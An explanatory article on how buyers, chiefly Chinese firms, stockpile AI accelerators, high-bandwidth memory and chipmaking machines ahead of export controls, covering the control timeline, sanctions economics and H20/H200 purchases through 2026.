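# Stockpiling AI chips and chipmaking equipment against sanctions and supply disruption

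## AI chips, chipmaking tools and the restrictions on them

Stockpiling AI hardware means buying chips, memory and chipmaking machines before a supplier or a government cuts off sales. Chinese companies have stocked up ahead of American restrictions, which widened sharply in October 2022. American and allied buyers also risk losing supply, because much of theirs comes from factories in Taiwan. The central product is the *accelerator*, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that a set of accelerators can perform. A developer needs compute to train a model and more to run it for users, so a shortage of accelerators limits both how capable its models can become and how many people it can serve.

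No country carries out every step of making an accelerator, and some steps have only one to three suppliers worldwide. A government with legal authority over one of those suppliers can cause a *cut-off*, the moment when deliveries stop, as can a blockade or an earthquake.

### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories, designs the H200. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it. TSMC is the largest *foundry*, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Chinese counterparts are Huawei, which designs the Ascend line, and the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes it. At the end of 2024, SMIC was basically the only Chinese firm that might be capable of making advanced AI chips, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center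 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and other machines deposit thin films, etch material away, heat the wafer, clean it and check it for faults. Lithography is a small part of the equipment list, though it gets most of the public attention. When Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023, only four were for lithography and eleven were for deposition, according to IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

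Two kinds of lithography machine matter here. *Deep ultraviolet* (DUV) machines are the older kind. *Extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print finer features. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of EUV machines, as AP's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September* notes, and it has never sold one to China. In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for a sale to SMIC, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. SMIC has had to use DUV machines with a technique called multipatterning, which prints one dense layer as several sparser patterns, one after another. This takes more steps and more machine time per wafer, but it works well enough that SMIC has used it to make Huawei's AI chips with what the industry calls 7-nanometre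 technology.

The six largest chipmaking equipment companies by revenue are ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Advantest. China's own toolmakers have grown fast from a low base. According to CSIS, they supplied 9.6 percent, by value, of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Sanford Bernstein put the share at 15 percent. Almost all the equipment they supplied was for making older generations of chip.

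Once the wafer is complete, the foundry cuts it into *dies*, which are single pieces of processed silicon. A die still needs fast memory to become an accelerator. Training and running a large model means moving enormous quantities of numbers in and out of memory, and a processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) solves this with a stack of memory chips, joined by vertical connections through the silicon, that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia accelerator. CSIS reported that, as of December 2024, Huawei bought its HBM from the same three companies, chiefly Samsung.

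Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory. In TSMC's version, Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS), the HBM stacks and the processor share one silicon base with very dense wiring between them. A server maker mounts several of the finished packages, called accelerators, in a server with networking and cooling, and a data centre operator links thousands of these servers so that they can work on one model. At the end of 2024 an accelerator cost tens of thousands of dollars. The largest data centres held as many as 100,000 accelerators, and industry leaders were already talking about data centres with a million.

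A cloud company that orders finished accelerators gets the die, memory and packaging in one purchase. Huawei wants to produce its own accelerators, so it has to secure dies, HBM and packaging separately, and the foundry that supplies it has to secure chipmaking machines. A single missing input can stop production, even if the others are well stocked.

### Reserves, front-loading and machines

A *stockpile*, in the broad sense, is everything a buyer obtains ahead of a cut-off. It can take two forms, which look identical in trade statistics. A *reserve* is hardware or material that the buyer holds unused against a future shortage. *Front-loading* means buying hardware earlier than planned and using it at once. Suppose a company buys two years' worth of accelerators in one year. If it stores half of them, it has paid for compute that it can't use yet, and the hardware loses value in storage.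 Installing them all provides the compute immediately but leaves the company with no spares when the cut-off comes.

In practice, a chipmaker can end up with a reserve of machines without planning to, if it buys them for immediate use but has no room for them. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch-based toolmaker, told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the machines they had bought. CSIS took this as effectively confirming that many of the machines had yet to be installed.

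The type of good a buyer stockpiles matters at least as much as whether it goes unused. A stockpile of HBM shrinks as accelerators are built, because each stack goes into one accelerator. Theamount in stock and the rate of production determine the month in which the memory runs out. Running a model does not use up accelerators, but they do wear out, and they become less competitive as rivals install newer ones that do more calculation for the same money and electricity.

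A stockpile of HBM can supply only a fixed number of future accelerators, whereas a factory with working lithography machines can produce wafers every month for as long as the machines run. Cutting off sales of new machines therefore limits the factory's growth but doesn't stop its existing production. The machines still need spare parts, materials and skilled maintenance, much of it from the original manufacturer, so a cut-off that includes these does more damage than one that stops only new sales. These differences affect a programme's *endurance*, meaning how long it can pursue its goal after a cut-off with its stockpile and domestic output. Two countries that have spent the same amount on hardware can differ widely in endurance if one bought memory and the other bought machines.

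One government may also threaten another with a cut-off. *Nonkinetic coercion* is pressure without physical attack, including sanctions, export controls and cyber operations. The *sender* is the state that threatens or imposes the measure, and the *target* is the state it is directed at. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that one state's bid for superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field) endangers other states whether that state succeeds or loses control of the AI. They therefore expect states to deter such bids by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A threat to stop deliveries of chips or machines is aimed at the same kind of project without an attack on anyone's territory, but it puts pressure on the target only to the extent that the project still needs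 the deliveries.

### How the controls work

An *export control* forbids the sale of a product to certain buyers or requires a government licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these controls. For the most sensitive products, BIS usually requires a licence and announces in advance a "presumption of denial", which amounts to a ban with possible exceptions. Controls that depend on the buyer or the use are harder to enforce than those that cover a whole country, since much of the equipment for older chips also works for advanced ones. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the exporters.

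Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if their production depended on American technology, software or tools. The first Trump administration used this reasoning in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, because TSMC's factories relied on American equipment. Since December 2024 the same reasoning has covered HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung. The December 2024 equipment rule exempts exports from countries with equivalent controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the restrictions on toolmakers rely partly on Dutch and Japanese licensing.

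The main measures since 2022, by the date on which each took effect, are these:

- 7 October 2022: the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools bound for China, with the tool controls in force at once and the chip controls from 21 October, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
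- 23 July 2023: Japan's licence requirement for chipmaking equipment took effect for all destinations, as the documents in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* show.
- 1 September 2023: the Dutch licence requirement for certain advanced chipmaking machines took effect, the date given in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).
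- 17 November 2023: the American chip rule of October 2023 took effect, with new technical thresholds and a wider list of countries, under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 7 September 2024: the Dutch government extended its requirement to more types of DUV machine, with case-by-case review and no outright ban, in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).
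- 2 December 2024: the United States added controls on HBM, with compliance due from 31 December, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- 9 April 2025: the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, as NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in its quarterly results.
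- 15 January 2026: the permission to sell H200s to China that the Trump administration had announced in December 2025 took legal form, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: the United States extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

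Unlike the other entries, the January 2026 change loosened the restrictions. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but set strict conditions. An exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

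The November rule deals with a different gap. Since 17 November 2023 a company with its headquarters in China has needed a licence to buy controlled accelerators even through a subsidiary abroad, a point that BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. Cloud computing offered another route, since a company can rent accelerators it could not get a licence to own. The new rule requires a licence once a data centre, or a linked group of them, supplies such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that BIS uses to rate chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip just under the January rule's ceiling rates almost 21,000 units, so fewer than 600 such chips would reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of a large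 data centre. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies. (Readers of the official text should know that BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", under an executive order. It does not mean superintelligence in the sense above.)

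The date a government announces a measure matters almost as much as the date it takes effect, because buyers can still order in between. The H20 restriction left no such interval, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The HBM rule left about four weeks, and Japan allowed two months. When companies complained that the October 2022 rule was too abrupt, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The Dutch government gave almost six months, announcing its tool controls to parliament on 8 March 2023 and enforcing them from 1 September. Attentive buyers could also order before any announcement, because American officials had indicated since 2022 that they would update the controls every year.

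## Why buyers stock up before a cut-off, and how much is worth holding

Early buying starts with a signal that a control may be coming, such as an official's remark, a press leak or an ally's restriction on a similar product. Buyers bring forward their orders, and if they expect a long cut-off, they also order more in total. Deliveries lag because suppliers first sell their existing stock and then need months to make more. Customs offices record goods on arrival, so a surge in imports can show up well after the signal that caused it. Once the control takes effect, imports fall, partly because sales stop and partly because buyers have already covered some of their needs.

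Stocking up before a control makes trade figures easy to misread. Suppose a chipmaker that normally buys 100 machines a year buys 160 in the last year before a control and 40 in the year after. Its imports fall by 75 percent, but it still receives 200 machines over the two years, the same as without the control, so the control starts to hurt it only in the third year.

The delivery lag also determines how much a notice period helps buyers. The four weeks before the American memory controls took full effect were enough to ship finished stock but not to make much more. The Dutch government's notice of almost six months gave toolmakers time to finish machines already in production.

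### Do threats of sanctions really raise trade?

Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, compared the effects of threatened and imposed sanctions, using data for 1960 to 2009. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from characteristics such as their size and distance, to compare trade under sanctions with the trade otherwise expected. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between sender and target, while threats increased it. This pattern held for food and medicine, and across different types of sanction. Afesorgbor suggested that people on both sides may have been stockpiling before the sanctions arrived.

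If stockpiling is the reason, the rise should depend on who makes the threat. A buyer has reason to stock up when the seller threatens to stop selling, but much less when its own government threatens to stop selling something else. *Winning the War* (Allen, 2019) examined the two directions of trade separately, using data on 180 countries from 1950 to 2005. When the exporting country made the threat, its sales to the target rose by 43 percent, but there was no statistically significant change when the importing country made it. Threatened countries also bought 42 percent more from their largest suppliers outside the dispute, so they were looking for other sources too.

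This fits stockpiling well, but Allen also found that sanctions imposed by the exporter had no significant effect on its sales to the target. If the sanctions barely reduced sales, it is odd that buyers prepared for them so heavily. One possible reason is that the category is broad, including travel bans and suspended aid as well as embargoes. Yearly totals for all goods also can't show whether the extra purchases were of the threatened goods. Governments may also tend to threaten countries with which their trade is already growing.

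More detailed evidence from Russia points the other way. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs records with the dates on which nine governments sanctioned particular products. It focuses on sanctions imposed after April 2022, which traders had time to anticipate. It compares shipments of each product from countries about to sanction it with shipments of the same product from elsewhere, allowing for shocks that hit all of a country's exports. Relative to other trade, shipments fell by an average of 34 percent before the sanctions took effect and by 47 percent afterwards. There was no sign of Russian buyers stocking up directly from the sanctioning countries.

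Egorov and colleagues think exporters may have been winding down relationships they expected to lose, though they consider the exact mechanism unclear. Russian buyers did turn to other routes, and imports of the affected products from countries friendly to Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose months before any government had sanctioned those products.

Stockpiling therefore requires willing sellers as well as worried buyers. Western companies had many reasons to leave Russia in 2022, including consumer boycotts and difficulties with payment and transport. Chip and equipment makers, by contrast, have mostly wanted to keep their Chinese customers, and an exporter that expects to lose a market next year has good reason to fill every order it can this year. Afesorgbor's explanation thus seems more likely to apply to AI hardware than the Russian pattern does, but it doesn't hold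 for all sanctions.

### What the economics of oil reserves can teach

Much of the theory of reserves dates from the years after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling strategies and cartel prices*, studied how a country that imports from a cartel could use a stockpile to lower future prices. Their simplest model has two periods. In the first, the cartel sets a price, consumers buy what they want to use, and the government buys a stockpile at the same price. In the second, the cartel sets a new price and the government releases the stockpile. The model assumes that production and storage are free and that neither side can make binding promises.

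If consumers want *K − ap* units at price *p*, and the government has stored *S* units, the cartel's best price in the second period is *(K − S)/2a*. Each stored unit lowers that price because it leaves the cartel less demand to exploit. With an interest rate of 5 percent per period, the cartel charges 3.4 percent more than the ordinary monopoly price in the first period and 27.6 percent less in the second. The importing country is 7.7 percent better off after paying for the stockpile. The cartel's revenue also rises, by 6.0 percent, because it makes more of its sales early. Over ten periods, the gains grow to 23.0 percent for the country and 12.5 percent for the cartel.

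Nichols and Zeckhauser treat an embargo as a special case, in which the import price becomes infinite. But their cartel only wants money, and a government that cuts off chips gives up revenue on purpose. The exporter and its government can then want opposite things, because early orders bring the exporter revenue while weakening the government's measure. (Sellers don't always benefit from stockpiling, either. As Antoniou and Fiocco (2018), in *Strategic inventories under limited commitment*, note, other research on storable goods has found that it reduces the producer's profits when buyers expect higher prices, especially if the producer can't commit to future prices.)

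Bergstrom, Loury and Persson (1985), in *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves*, took up a problem closer to that of a chip buyer, namely how to manage a reserve under the threat of an embargo. A large part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how long an embargo will last. A unit used today is worth today's shortage price, *P*. A unit kept for a year is worth next year's shortage price, *P′*, if the embargo continues, but only the normal price, *P₀*, if it has ended. With a chance *q* that it ends within the year and an interest rate *r*, using the unit and keeping it are equally good when

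*P = [(1 − q)P′ + qP₀] / (1 + r)*.

In an illustrative embargo, the normal price is 100, the shortage price is 300, interest is 5 percent, and there is a 25 percent chance that the embargo ends within a year. Keeping a barrel of oil for that year makes sense only if the shortage price will reach about 387. If the good is instead a chip that will be worth only 65 percent as much as a new one after a year, the shortage price for a new chip would have to reach about 613. A government should therefore ration oil over a long embargo but use most of a chip reserve early.

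Bahel (2011) modelled an oil importer that faces embargoes of uncertain timing and length and can invest in research on a substitute that would free it from the threat. Its incentive to do this research grew as its reserve ran down. By the same logic, a large stock of foreign accelerators could weaken the case for buying immature domestic ones.

Results for oil don't carry over to chips, mainly because chips age. When Nichols and Zeckhauser added production and storage costs based loosely on those of oil, the importing country's gain over ten periods fell only from 23.0 to 22.7 percent. They assumed a storage cost of $0.10 per barrel per year, or about 1.3 percent of the monopoly price that their figures imply. A chip can easily lose a third of its value in a year. If the two-period equations include that kind of loss and 5 percent interest, a country that has to pay the ordinary monopoly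 price stores nothing once the good loses 30 percent of its usefulness between periods.

Other assumptions also fit chips badly. The model assumes that demand is the same in every period and that the cartel sells any quantity at its chosen price. But demand for compute has grown quickly and chip factories have limited capacity, so a large advance order may wait in a queue or displace another customer's order. Oil is also used up when it is burned, while an accelerator keeps working after it leaves the warehouse. The main results do fit chips better than oil in one respect, because they apply to goods without a fixed total supply, and the supply of oil in the ground is fixed.

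### When one more chip is worth holding

For a buyer who is deciding whether to hold one more unit for another year, a simple rule captures most of this. Hold it if

*chance of a cut-off within the year × shortage premium > cost of holding it for the year*.

The shortage premium is how much more a unit would be worth in a cut-off than in normal times. The cost of holding the unit includes storage, interest on the money tied up, and the value it loses while idle.

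Suppose a chip costs 100, loses 35 percent of its price per year while idle, and would be worth an extra 200 percent in a shortage. The holding cost is 35 and the premium is 200, so the chip is worth holding if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 35/200, or 17.5 percent. Adding 5 percent interest raises the threshold to 20 percent. The threshold is also quite sensitive to the premium. If the extra 200 percent applies to the chip's value after a year of ageing, which is 65, the premium is 130 and the threshold, without interest, is about 27 percent.

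The rule also gives the size of the reserve, because the premium shrinks as the reserve grows. The first chips taken out of storage would go to the most urgent work and later ones to less valuable uses. Suppose the premium is 200 when the warehouse is empty and falls in a straight line to zero at twelve months' supply. With a 25 percent chance of a cut-off and a holding cost of 35, the buyer should stop adding chips when the premium falls to 140, at 3.6 months' supply. At 50 percent, the buyer should continue to 7.8 months. Doubling the risk more than doubles the reserve in this example, so a modest change in political expectations can produce a big change in orders.

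This rule is for a buyer who cares only about the average outcome. A company that would go bankrupt in a shortage, or a state that fears for its security, would reasonably hold more. The rule also treats the chance of a cut-off as fixed, although a stockpile may change the sender's decision. A later section covers this bargaining effect.

The threshold is much lower if the buyer uses the chips at once, because an installed chip does useful work while it loses value. If a chip bought a year early earns 35 after electricity and other running costs, its earnings cancel its loss of value. Only the interest is left, and the threshold falls to 2.5 percent.

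| Good (illustrative figures, price = 100, shortage premium = 200) | Yearly loss of value or storage cost | Interest | Yearly earnings | Net holding cost | Chance of cut-off needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oil in storage | 1.3 | 5 | 0 | 6.3 | 3.2% |
| Idle chip | 35 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| Chip bought early and used | 35 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 2.5% |

The assumed earnings of 35 are not especially generous. In a competitive market for renting compute, owners have to earn roughly enough to cover their chips' loss of value plus interest, or they would stop buying. A company with profitable work waiting can therefore buy early at almost no extra cost, and even a small risk of a cut-off justifies doing so. But the company needs electricity, data-centre space and customers, and each additional chip will probably do less valuable work than the one before. Chips that it can't install cost as much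 to hold as any other idle reserve.

### Why companies may hold too little or too much

A company weighs its own losses in a shortage, while a state also weighs everyone else's. Suppose a spare chip would be worth an extra 100 to a cloud company in a cut-off and an extra 200 to the state, which also counts the harm to research and defence. If holding the chip costs 35, doing so is worthwhile for the company when the chance of a cut-off is at least 35 percent, and for the state when it is at least 17.5 percent. Between those two levels, the state would want a reserve that the company won't hold.

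Nichols and Zeckhauser give further reasons why private buyers may store too little. The risks may deter them, and they may expect the government to impose price controls or a tax on excess profits in the kind of crisis that would make their stocks valuable. If a larger stockpile makes an embargo less likely, every buyer in the country benefits, including those that stored nothing. The same problem arises between countries. In the two-period model, two equally large importers that act independently hold less than 60 percent of the stockpile that a single importer would.

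Buyers can also stockpile too much. *Stockpiling and Shortages* (Klumpp and Su, 2024) studies the rush for toilet paper during the COVID-19 pandemic. Consumers who expect a shortage buy extra, which worsens the shortage and encourages more people to do the same. This can happen when supply falls short of demand and prices don't rise to close the gap. The market for accelerators can be similar when a manufacturer rations scarce chips at set prices. Hoarding can still do harm when prices are free to rise. According to *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, much of the rapid rise in crude oil prices during two of the three preceding supply shocks had been attributed to private companies building up inventories in the hope of a profit.

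A state that wants its own chip industry has another reason to think that companies buy too much abroad. Each foreign accelerator a company buys early can take a sale from a domestic manufacturer that needs customers to improve its product, and the buyer has little reason to consider this.

Dresch argued in 1984 that states should leave stockpiling strategic materials for wartime to private companies, which he thought would be more efficient and more likely to hold the right amount. A government that builds a reserve still has to allow for what companies already hold. American law in 1975 set a target of one billion barrels for the national oil reserve. *Strategic oil stocks and public-private interactions*, which modelled public and private inventories together, put the best public reserve well below that, unless disruptions were likely to be severe or long.

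Governments have less reason to stockpile idle accelerators than oil, because accelerators lose value so fast. Where companies have unused power and space, a state could get more protection for its money by helping them buy chips before a cut-off.

### How senders try to limit early buying

Announcing a cut-off date in advance almost guarantees a rush. Once buyers are sure that a cut-off will come in six months, the chance in the holding rule is close to 100 percent. For the chip in the example, the lost value would be about 17.5 and the premium 200, so buyers should buy as many as they can afford and suppliers can deliver.

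A control that takes effect immediately, as the US controls on chipmaking tools did in October 2022, leaves buyers no time to stock up and exporters no time to adjust. Exporters may be stuck with goods made for a market that has just closed, and officials who skip a public consultation are more likely to make mistakes in the rule. Surprise controls can also increase stockpiling over time, because buyers who have learned to expect them have reason to keep more in stock at all times, at least of goods they can use.

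A letter to an individual company is faster still, because the government doesn't have to write a rule for the whole industry. The H20 restriction reached Nvidia this way, and the company took a large charge as a result. Competitors with similar products can keep selling until they receive letters of their own, so once news of the first letter gets out, their customers have a strong reason to order quickly.

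Quantity caps allow some stockpiling but limit its size. The January 2026 rule caps Chinese purchases at half the American volume, so a Chinese buyer can't place one enormous order ahead of a feared ban unless American purchases have already made room for it. With a cap, however, the sender gives up on denying the product altogether, and someone has to count shipments accurately. This cap also rises as American customers buy more, and buyers who expect the policy to be reversed have a strong reason to use the whole allowance as soon as it becomes available.

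A country imposing sanctions may be able to discourage early buying by being vague about what it will restrict next. This seems to have worked against Russia. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the escalation of sanctions after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, and that two-thirds of the loss was in goods that were at risk of sanctions but not sanctioned by the exporting country. The result depended on exporters pulling back. If they would rather sell as much as possible while they can, vagueness may just lead customers to stock up on a wider range of products.

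Rerouting and the need for allies complicate all of these methods. A licence requirement for every destination, like Japan's, makes it harder to buy through a third country but adds paperwork to sales to friendly ones. Allied governments have their own procedures and timetables. The Japanese controls took effect more than nine months after the American tool controls of October 2022, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers could still order from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and their imports of chipmaking tools surged in 2023. To close such a gap, several governments would have to agree on a control and prepare it in secret.

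## Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips ahead of restrictions

For several years Nvidia designed accelerators for China that stayed just within US export limits, and the US government kept tightening those limits. After the United States restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia offered the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. The October 2023 rule blocked sales of those chips too. In the first half of 2024 Nvidia introduced the much weaker H20, which needed a licence from April 2025. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to think that they might soon lose access to whichever Nvidia chips they could still buy.

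President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the far more powerful H200, but the Chinese government then limited imports of the chip.

### The A800, the H800 and the rush for the H20

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts Chinese purchases of A800s and H800s before the ban at 790,000, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. This total covers the whole time the two chips were on sale, so it doesn't separate purchases made early for fear of a ban from those the companies would have made anyway. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia in 2025, well over a year after the ban, that many large models still relied on H100s and H800s bought earlier for their training, and that the major cloud companies also used them to run models for customers.

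In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. They asked Nvidia for a total of about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally delivered by the end of May 2025. One of Nikkei Asia's sources valued the orders at more than $12 billion, or about $12,000 per chip. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth by the time the licence requirement took effect in April 2025. If that means $3 billion to $6 billion, the companies received 250,000 to 500,000 chips, enough for three to six months.

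On these figures, the lack of notice kept at least half of the order from arriving on time. But a Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had expected the curb and that every major company had been stocking up, since the H20 was legal and performed well. The cut-off was also short, as the American government had issued licences for H20 sales by August 2025 (Carroll 2026, *Nvidia's chips are back in China?*).

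No public data show how many H20s companies installed and how many they stored, but most of the evidence suggests front-loading. Demand for compute in China surged in early 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its models, and in February Tencent began building DeepSeek's AI into its messaging app WeChat. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba, who met both companies after the restriction, said they still planned to build more data centres that year. Companies with this much work waiting could use extra chips immediately, so the cost of buying early was low under the holding rule described earlier. Some H20s probably sat idle for a few months until buildings and power connections were ready.

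### Licences, import permits and the H200

The H200 is much better for training than the H20. Nikkei Asia put the H20 at roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training, and the H200 is about as fast as the H100, with more memory. By early January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for delivery that year, according to Reuters reporting that Carroll cites. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and asked TSMC about making more. Under Trump's arrangement, the American government would take 25 percent of the revenue from the sales.

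Each shipment needed an American export licence and the Chinese government's consent to import it. The primary evidence on the licences is a set of BIS records that Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, made public on 19 November 2026 through the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), a summary in these records dated 11 May 2026 lists 879,868 chips approved under 21 applications. That total includes AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, though Nvidia had applied to sell Tencent 445,000. Alibaba had approval for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

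These approvals capped what exporters could ship. BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", and in July Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Many more had moved by early November, but most had stopped in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

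| Stage | Chips | When | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies | more than 2 million H200s | by early January 2026 | Carroll |
| American licences requested | 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs | December 2025 to May 2026 | J News Network |
| American licences approved | 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs | December 2025 to May 2026 | J News Network |
| Likely limit on Chinese import approvals | fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 | AsiaOne |
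| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Obtained by several large internet companies | about 10,000 H200s each | by early November 2026 | AsiaOne |

The licence requests exceed the reported orders by more than a million chips. AMD's chips may account for some of the difference. Some demand may also be counted twice, because Chinese customers could buy either directly from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, as TrendForce noted. Companies that expect to receive only part of what they request also have a reason to request more than they need. The requests are therefore a poor measure of how many chips Chinese companies could have used.

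### Why the Chinese government held buyers back

*China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (Sriram, 2026) relays a report by the Information, a technology news site, that Chinese officials asked some technology companies in the first week of January 2026 to halt their H200 orders. The officials reportedly wanted to prevent a rush to stockpile before the government decided whether to allow the chips and on what conditions. Companies had two reasons to order at once. The American government could withdraw its permission, and their own government could refuse imports or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips. Large deliveries would have made the Chinese decision largely irrelevant.

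The Chinese government limited imports mainly because it wants to rely less on American technology and its own chip designers need customers. Two million H200s would have met much of the demand that could otherwise go to Huawei and its smaller rivals. The Information expected the government to require purchases of domestic chips, and the Financial Times had earlier reported a plan to make buyers justify their need for Nvidia hardware. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) also attributes the delay to security concerns.

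Chinese officials restricted purchases of the H200 but did not ban them. In January they said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, according to ICTbusiness' *US Approves Nvidia Exports to China*. In July they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. This division makes sense for a government that wants both strong models and a domestic chip industry. Chinese chips have had the most trouble matching Nvidia's in training, where Nvidia's software is a large part of its advantage. Inference also requires many chips, so favoring domestic suppliers for it gives them a large market.

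The limits left Chinese developers with a much smaller stock of foreign chips. Domestic manufacturers received more orders as a result, but they could not make enough chips to fill the gap. If the American government was likely to close the market again, early 2026 was the time to import as many H200s as possible. Whether the limits were a mistake depends largely on how quickly domestic manufacturers can expand.

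### Chips in Hong Kong and prices on the mainland

The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the clearest case of Nvidia chips sitting unused in large numbers. They were waiting for Chinese import approval, and nobody seems to have planned them as a reserve. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips arrived legally, they had already passed American licensing. A new American ban would not physically remove them, and the Chinese government could add a large amount of compute within months by letting them into the mainland, if companies had the power and space to install them.

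Reuters' figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would pay for only about 80,000 chips. Earlier sales can't explain much of the gap either, given Kessler's testimony in July. Nvidia may have moved unsold chips to Hong Kong, some chips may have come through unlicensed channels, or Reuters' two anonymous sources may have overestimated the stock.

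By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (well over $800,000), about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Servers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, cost more than 20 million yuan. An H200 would normally have lost a good part of its value over that year, but the shortage outweighed the ageing, and anyone who had stored H200s since 2025 would have made a large profit. The price increase reflects more than American controls, because Chinese import limits also kept chips scarce and sellers in an unofficial market charge extra for legal risk.

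Large companies also turned to a weaker product that they could still buy legally. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is about three times the number and value of the H20 chips the same three companies ordered in 2025. They again appear to be buying a permitted chip in bulk before it can be restricted. The reported figures are for orders, and the H20 episode suggests that the cards may not all arrive.

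In mid-November Nvidia stopped selling Hopper chips to China, although it still had American licences. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, and Nvidia left licensed Hopper sales out of its forecasts. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, pointed to the effect of national security concerns on Nvidia's markets. In its statements about the halt, Nvidia referred to the H200 and related chips but did not mention the RTX Pro 5500.

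### How many chips arrive by smuggling?

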